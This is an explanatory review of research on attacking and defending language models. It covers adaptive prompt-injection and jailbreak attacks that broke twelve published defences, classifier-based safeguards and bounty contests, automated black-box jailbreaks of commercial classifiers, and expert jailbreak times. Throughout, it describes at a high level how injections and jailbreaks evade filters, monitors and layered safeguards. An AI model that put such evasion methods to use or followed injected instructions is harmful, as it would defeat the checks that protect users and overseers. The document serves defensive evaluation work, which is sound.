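Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences have since become weaker than tests of image defences were a decade ago. Developers often reuse published lists of attack prompts, or run a general method such as GCG without tailoring it to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences with attacks that share one loop:

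1. Propose new candidate prompts.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that writes them, and start again.

The loop had four versions. The gradient version was GCG. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model wrote a prompt, received the response and its score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. Training on the results of many such sessions then updated its weights. The attacker model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

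The search version did not change the attacker model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations on earlier attempts, and a second model scored each one from 1 to 10. The program stored good attempts of different lengths and styles separately, so that one early success didn't displace the rest. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth version, people proposed and selected the attempts themselves.

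### Twelve defences in four families

Only two of the twelve defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. For each defence, the table compares the ASR of fixed or weaker attacks with that of the adaptive attacks.

| Problem | Defence | Family | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | RPO | Prompting | – | 96–98% |
| Jailbreaks | Circuit Breakers | Training | 3.8% | 100% |
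| Prompt injection | Spotlighting | Prompting | about 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt injection | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | about 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt injection | StruQ | Training | near zero | 100% |
| Prompt injection | Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Prompt injection | Protect AI | Filtering | 15% | 90% |
| Prompt injection | PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% |
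| Prompt injection | Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% |
| Prompt injection | Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | near zero | bypassed every time |
| Prompt injection | MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

In the rows for the four filters and MELON, the protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 3.8% for Circuit Breakers is the average from the earlier study of that defence. The description of StruQ's original result comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Nasr and colleagues give no earlier percentage for RPO in their text.

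Prompting defences add instructions for the model. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. Successful injections against Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help. RPO, which uses a system prompt optimised against earlier and automated attacks, failed against new ones.

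Training-based defences change the model's weights. Circuit Breakers trains a model to interrupt its own harmful answers, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to treat outside material as data and ignore any instructions in it. Many successful attacks against these defences imitated system messages. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks failed there too, and only training against newly optimised attacks gave real protection.

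Filters are hard to tighten because many of the injections that got through looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to block them would block many harmless notes too. Stacking several filters didn't stop the attacks either. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that detectors based on unrelated signals force the attacker to evade all of them at once. That should make attacks harder, but by less than multiplying the detectors' miss rates suggests. If two independent filters each miss 10% of ordinary injections, together they miss 1%, but an attacker who gets feedback from both will search for prompts in that 1%.

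The last family of defences relies on information the attacker doesn't have. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material the agent is reading. If both runs take the same action, such as sending an e-mail, an instruction in the material probably caused it. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. With information about how MELON works, the attacker model wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

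Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it. The reinforcement learning attacker got past this by redefining what the user's task meant, without openly replacing it. Its early attempts all failed, so a short test would have ended before the attack began to work. Then a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined those into a reliable attack.

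### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to hide in material that an AI agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. The contest covered only prompt injection, so it is indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it treats all participants as one attacker but gives the search only one run per scenario. If each of 200 people had a 2% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one succeeded. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

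A defence could make individual attempts much less likely to succeed and still be broken by someone. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But submission rates are a rough measure of a defence's value, because the contest rewarded the shortest successful text, which gave people who had already succeeded a reason to keep submitting variations. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%).

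### How much the figures prove

The figure of about 1% for Spotlighting, which rose to above 95%, comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The next table shows the same attacks on two other models. Its last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed when it was not under attack.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
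|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly why fixed tests are inadequate. The standard fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no added defence, yet the search succeeded in three-quarters of scenarios. A developer who used the standard attack to test a new defence on GPT-5 Mini would have recorded a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

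The same results suggest that some defences helped a little. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the test had only 80 scenarios and results can vary considerably between runs of the search. The researchers expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini as thoroughly as the other models, but they did not test this.

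PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A filter that blocks a large share of everything will also block some attacks, so its ASR means little without a measure of the harmless work it prevents.

The attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack. When attacking filters, the search received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, whereas a commercial product might show only a refusal. Nasr and colleagues also allowed large attack budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. But many attacks needed few queries. Among the scenarios where the search succeeded on Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini with MELON, it was 110.

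Readers also can't use the percentages to rank the twelve defences, because the tests used different tasks, models and attacks. The results don't show that every possible defence fails, either. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. They still recommend filters as one limited layer, since filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

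### Adaptive tests of jailbreak detectors

With only two jailbreak defences among the twelve, other studies have to supply more of the evidence on jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested existing jailbreak detectors against an attacker with full knowledge of them. The attack extends GCG. In its simplest form, the number to minimise becomes

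*L*_total = *L*_answer + λ × *L*_detection,

where the first term is low when the model is likely to agree to the request, the second is low when the detector sees nothing suspicious, and λ sets the balance between them. Attacks of this kind reduced the share of jailbreaks that the detectors caught to nearly zero. Harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous caused the opposite error and raised the number of false alarms. The attack needs the detector's gradients, so the result may not apply to private classifiers.

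Even a test that a defence's developers call adaptive may be too weak. JBShield is a defence that looks inside the model for two signals, one for toxic content and one for a jailbreak attempt. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% against a version of GCG modified to target those signals, but they did not describe the modified objective in detail or publish the code. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports other researchers' attempts to break the defence. Ordinary GCG did not get past the detector, and an attack that weakened the model's tendency to refuse did not reliably hide the two signals, so JBShield would have seemed secure if the testing had stopped there. The researchers then evaded the detector with an attack whose objective combined weakening refusal with hiding the signals.

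Earlier studies of prompt injection defences had found similar results to those of Nasr and colleagues. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested earlier in 2025, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

### How defence developers responded

The current version of Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues' *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports attack success rates below 10% for its 70-billion-parameter model on every fixed test, but 47.1% for an adaptive GCG attack. It acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection is not solved. David Wagner, who had helped to break the image defences in 2018, also worked on Meta-SecAlign, so the team already knew about the weakness of fixed tests.

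In October 2026, Sizhe Chen, the first author of *Meta-SecAlign*, proposed a replacement called *SecPO* with Wagner and three other researchers (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). They trace Meta-SecAlign's failure to two causes, one of which is that it trained on simple, fixed injections. For each training example, they instead had an attacker model make up to 240 attempts to break the current version of the model, then trained the model on the strongest attempt. Adversarial training for image classifiers uses the same idea.

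The other cause was a penalty meant to keep the model useful. Meta-SecAlign's training discourages the model from drifting away from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure the difference:

old penalty = β × KL(new model, injected input ‖ original model, injected input),

where β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an e-mail that contains a hidden instruction to print "Hacked". The original model would often print it, so the penalty pulls the new model towards obeying the attacker. SecPO changes what the new model is compared with:

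new penalty = β × KL(new model, injected input ‖ original model, clean input).

The new model now has to behave as the original would if the e-mail had contained no injection. The training program can calculate that behaviour because it added the injection itself and still has the clean e-mail.

The table gives ASRs for Qwen3.6 27B. The search attacks could make up to 800 attempts per case and the reinforcement learning attack 10.

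| Test | No defensive training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Agent tasks, Nasr and colleagues' search | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Simple instructions, the same search | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple instructions, Tree of Attacks | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple instructions, reinforcement learning | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO look almost equally good against the fixed attack, but their results against the search differ by 70 percentage points. The SecPO model also did as well as the original on ordinary tasks, so its resistance didn't come from refusing them.

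This is the strongest sign so far that training can withstand adaptive attacks of the kind that broke the earlier defences. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues, is one of SecPO's developers, which makes a badly run attack less likely. For the reinforcement learning test, the team trained a new attacker against each defended model. But these are the developers' own results, and the 8.8% is seven of 80 scenarios. The search attacks resemble the method that generated the training examples, and human attackers haven't tested the model in a contest. The main tests also assume that the attacker can't use gradients.

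SecPO doesn't directly protect against jailbreaks. It works because the agent can distinguish its user's text from outside text and ignore instructions in the outside text. In a jailbreak, the harmful instruction comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks.

### Rules outside the model

Another response is to stop relying on the model's judgement. Progent, one of several systems that do this, checks each action an agent tries to take against written rules. If the user has asked only for a summary of an e-mail, the rules can block the agent from sending one, however persuasive a hidden instruction is. To succeed, an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

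Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent on an agent that used Qwen2.5 7B. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to target Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They describe this as one small data point, because it covers one weak model and one attack template, with no optimised attack. A search with up to 800 attempts per scenario would provide much stronger evidence. The twelve defences in the earlier study also looked strong before anybody attacked them seriously.

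Partial protection may be more typical. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents that load add-on instructions called skills. After finishing the guard, its developers reran their original attack program against it with the same budget, so that the attacks could adapt. The guard reduced the ASR from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks that tampered with what a skill was supposed to do. An average over all the categories would have hidden how little the guard did against tampering.

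Scoring a defence that works by raising an alarm must also account for the alarm's timing. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. An early alarm may be enough to prevent harm even if the model was fooled, but it is little use if it comes after an agent has already sent money to an attacker.

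Rules about actions can protect an agent that handles e-mail or payments, but they do much less against a jailbreak meant to extract dangerous information. In that case the harm comes from the text of the answer, and blocking it requires judging what the text means.

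## What has got past the layered safeguards of deployed systems?

Any filter that has to judge the meaning of text will make mistakes, so developers combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes one such system, meant to stop people using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each layer makes an attack harder, but most also have drawbacks for honest users.

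| Layer | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Finding a wording that the model will answer | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| Input and output classifiers | Hiding the request and the answer from a separate model | Blocked questions in nearby subjects, and extra computing |
| Monitoring across requests | Keeping many attempts from looking connected | Less privacy, because the company analyses past conversations |
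| Account bans | Obtaining new accounts | Loss of access after a mistaken ban |
| Rapid repair | Losing a working jailbreak, often within days | More false refusals if the repair is too broad |

Safety training and real-time classifiers act while the user waits, so they have to be fast. Monitoring can happen afterwards, which lets Anthropic use larger, slower classifiers. The company exempts some customers from the real-time classifiers after checking who they are and why they need the exemption. An attacker could steal an exempt customer's access key, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and for jailbreaks for sale.

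### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic calls its safety classifiers Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution", or list of rules, used to train them. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the process:

1. People write rules for permitted and forbidden content. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for example, and a recipe for mustard gas is not.
2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds.
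3. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers train the classifiers on all this text, along with a collection of ordinary harmless requests and answers.

The developers use the rules about permitted content to train the classifiers not to block everything on a sensitive subject. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

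In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model generated it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the chance that the full answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to its summary of *Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computing. In 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

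The 86% starting point is high partly because the researchers had discarded prompts that didn't work on a model without safety training. They also tested a sample of prompts written by human red-teamers, many of whom had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. On that sample, even a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this only to 14%, but adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

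### What human red-teamers found

Those prompts came from Anthropic's ten-question red-teaming test, a bug-bounty programme that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the version they attacked was too strict for a real product, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

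The most successful participants mainly exploited the marking scheme. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, while others drew out very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software fault. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

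In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, after working an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

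The contest was easier in some ways than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal without expertise might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same weakness.

### The 2026 version

Further tests showed that attackers could get past classifiers that read requests and answers separately. They could spread a request across harmless-looking pieces, or get an answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

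To reduce the cost, they used a cheap check on every exchange and a more careful one only on those that looked suspicious. The average cost is

cost = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two checks and *q* is the share of exchanges that get the second. In an intermediate version, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units.

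The final version uses a linear probe for the first check. As the guarded model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations, and the probe combines them into a single estimate:

P(harmful) = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*),

where ψ is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are learned in training, and σ converts any number into a probability. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which brings the average cost down to about 0.055 units, or an eighth of the intermediate version's. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the whole system at about 1%.

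Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards.

| Version | Computing, relative to the earlier pair | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
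| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Intermediate two-stage version | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, but this compares the final version's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. In the table, refusals fall by only about a third, and both middle versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

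There is good evidence that reading both sides of a conversation makes the system harder to jailbreak. Red-teamers found eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries to the three newer versions, when they would have found about 19 at the earlier pair's rate. The evidence that the final version is the most secure is weaker. At the old rate, red-teamers would have found three to four attacks in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and some of the questions changed.

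Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail. That result is encouraging, but participants in the intermediate version's bounty programme didn't find one either. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

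### What stacking layers adds

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to study layered safeguards on an open system. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) put input and output classifiers around Qwen3 14B. They let the classifiers refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for most products but favours the defence.

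The most effective fixed attack tested, the persuasion-based PAP, succeeded on 0% of a set of clearly dangerous requests against the best set of classifiers tested. An attack designed for layered systems then succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 attempts each. Developing it took 507 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

Another version of the attack, developed against simpler safeguards and then transferred to this system, succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 processor-hours. An outsider might not be able to match this result, because the researchers chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual classifiers.

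The layers still gave some protection, since even the 71% was lower than PAP's success rate on the model without classifiers. The output classifiers checked only complete answers, and McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do. They also report weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, but the percentages apply only to the open system.

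Layers add much less protection if the attacker can tell which one blocked a request. A combination lock with three dials has 1,000 possible settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make all refusals look alike. They also recommend running every check even after one has blocked the request, so that response times don't reveal which one it was. To make attacks harder to transfer, developers should keep their classifiers private and avoid releasing closely related ones.

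### An automated attack on commercial classifiers

AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested, though Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. In 2026, AISI announced an attack that automates part of this work. Its paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

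Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to defeat its classifiers, and that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had defeated GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written jailbreaks.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
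|---|---|---|
| Approximate cost | $330 | $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score on new questions | 25.5%, or 68% with simple extra prompting | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with extra prompting | 94.3% |

The questions were about biological misuse, and the attack had not used them during its search. The scores measure how many of the expected technical details appeared in the answers, so an average of 68% is not an attack success rate and does not mean that the model fully answered 68% of the questions.

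The costs cover only running the attack. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. AISI has withheld the code, the jailbreaks and some details to make the attack harder to copy. Anthropic's classifiers are meant mainly to stop attackers with less skill and smaller budgets.

The attack didn't have to overcome every layer, because AISI used accounts exempt from bans. The automated search targeted only the classifiers, and the researchers used a jailbreak found by a person to get past the main model's safety training. They say such jailbreaks are much easier to find than ones that defeat the classifiers. AISI's announcement doesn't identify the version of Constitutional Classifiers, so the result may not apply to the 2026 system.

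Even with these limits, the result shows that hiding a classifier's scores is not enough to stop an automated search, because AISI's attack needed no feedback except whether the classifier had blocked each request.

### Looking for patterns across requests

Each query in AISI's attack cost about a twentieth of a cent or less, so the number of blocked requests is a bigger obstacle than the price. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues note in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the search sets off many flags, and AISI expects these would probably get an ordinary account banned. If a classifier flagged half of 660,000 queries and the provider banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts.

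AISI recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which examines many requests together. The attack is a general method for finding jailbreaks, so blocking one jailbreak doesn't stop the attacker from running the method again. Improving a classifier that sees only one conversation at a time may not be enough to stop the attack.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for a series of requests that closely resemble others the system has refused, and for a sudden change in what a user seems to want, such as a move from general questions to accessing sensitive data. Neither proves bad intent, because an honest user may also rephrase a refused question or change the subject.

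Monitoring works best while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Someone who already has a working one may trigger few flags, and a ban can't take back information the model has already given. McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack also left little to monitor, because it sent the target at most 40 queries per request, while AISI's search used hundreds of thousands.

AISI shared its results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication. Each company has developed measures against this attack, and both are working with AISI to test and improve their defences. AISI gives no figures for how well the new measures work.

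### Repairing reported jailbreaks

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations and retrain its classifiers on them. In a test with about 16,000 red-team prompts, it trained the classifiers on variations of the earlier half and tested them on the later half, and the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The later prompts came from the same red-teaming programme, so the result is weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of attack.

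Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the share of harmless biology questions blocked in one difficult test set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days, but that a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. In 2025, it forecast, based on its tests, that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available no more than about one day in every five to ten.

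The company can only repair jailbreaks it knows about. It offers $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal CBRN jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that reporting is still too difficult. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

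OpenAI's and Anthropic's CBRN programmes accept only approved participants, who must sign confidentiality agreements. It is unclear whether these agreements let someone who reports a jailbreak to one company warn another whose model has the same weakness. The companies judge the severity of each report by unpublished criteria. Anthropic has since opened a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, after the US government reportedly suspended access to that model over an alleged jailbreak. Anyone can use this channel without a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other companies.

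## Are frontier models getting harder to jailbreak?

The best-defended commercial models are getting harder to jailbreak. They now resist large collections of published jailbreak techniques that still work on some competing models, and experts can need hours instead of minutes to break them. But experts still succeed, and a developer's newest model isn't always its most resistant.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

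The best-known evidence of improvement comes from two tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on leading models released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer requests about biological misuse. The first search took 10 minutes, because the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

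The second result shows that at least one developer's safeguards could delay an expert for most of a working day. The two results don't establish a rate of progress, because AISI doesn't name the models, which may come from different developers. The seven hours also include the work of discovering a weakness, which the 10 minutes leave out because that weakness was already known.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. If an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of work, a 40-fold difference in time between one search on each model gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to about 1,600 for the true ratio of average search times. On this assumption, the second model was probably harder to break, but two searches are too few to tell how much harder.

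AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. That record can't show whether models are getting harder to jailbreak, because it would be the same whether each search took ten minutes or ten weeks. The time experts need to find a jailbreak is a better measure, but experts also improve. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies describes attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences get stronger. If red-teamers become more skilled each year, even a constant search time would mean that models had become harder to break.

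### Does capability make a model safer?

AISI attributes the gains mostly to the effort developers put into building and testing safeguards, not to smarter models. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often they resisted attacks from a public competition. In a linear fit, GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

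AISI's result seems to conflict with the finding by Panfilov and colleagues that more capable targets were harder to break. But the attackers in that study were language models, which a target could outclass, while the attackers in AISI's comparison were people. The models in the competition may also have had very different amounts of safety work behind them, which could hide a benefit from capability. A more capable model could still be safer when the safeguards are equally good, but AISI's result shows that a high exam score is a poor guide to whether a model will resist jailbreaks.

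### Expert tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In a more recent test on cyberattacks, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The earlier seven-hour figure came from a test on a different subject, so the shorter time doesn't show that models became easier to break.

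OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on the next model, in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards and AISI tried again. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

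The testers had far more information than an ordinary attacker. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. With this feedback, a tester can work on one layer of defence at a time, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of security tasks that can take hundreds of steps.

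| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The drop from 83% to 10% is good evidence that the outer safeguards help, because OpenAI had not yet repaired this weakness. The final 0% is weaker evidence, because it comes from testing the same unchanged jailbreak after OpenAI had studied it. Only a new search against the repaired system could show how much harder the next jailbreak would be to find.

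Any improvement over GPT-5.5 seems to come from these outer layers. When OpenAI tested the models without them, using multi-turn jailbreaks from its own red-teaming, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. On the most severe biology prompts, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. The share of harmless biology requests it answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol that read the model's internal activations and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for the model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder some honest users, so part of the increase may come from stricter blocking rather than better detection.

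Safeguards also have to improve as models become more capable, because a jailbreak that takes as long to find as before poses a greater risk if it unlocks a more dangerous model. OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 as "High" in cyber capability, the level below "Critical". Its next flagship model reached Critical, and OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra* that this requires stronger safeguards.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

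The times experts take to jailbreak models are hard to compare when different people test different models under different conditions. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks on models from four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques, including role-play, encodings and fabricated earlier messages, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

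All 1,500 attacks were static. Some sent a follow-up message, but its wording was fixed in advance and didn't depend on the target's answer.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. Testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers used three stages:

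1. Try each attack on 8 requests per domain, and continue in any domain where at least 4 succeed.
2. Try the remaining attacks on 24 new requests in that domain, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try the survivors on all 72 requests, and count an attack as universal if at least 54 succeed.

The first stage removes most weak attacks with little effort. An attack that works on 10% of requests has about a 0.5% chance of passing, compared with 97% for one that works on 75%.

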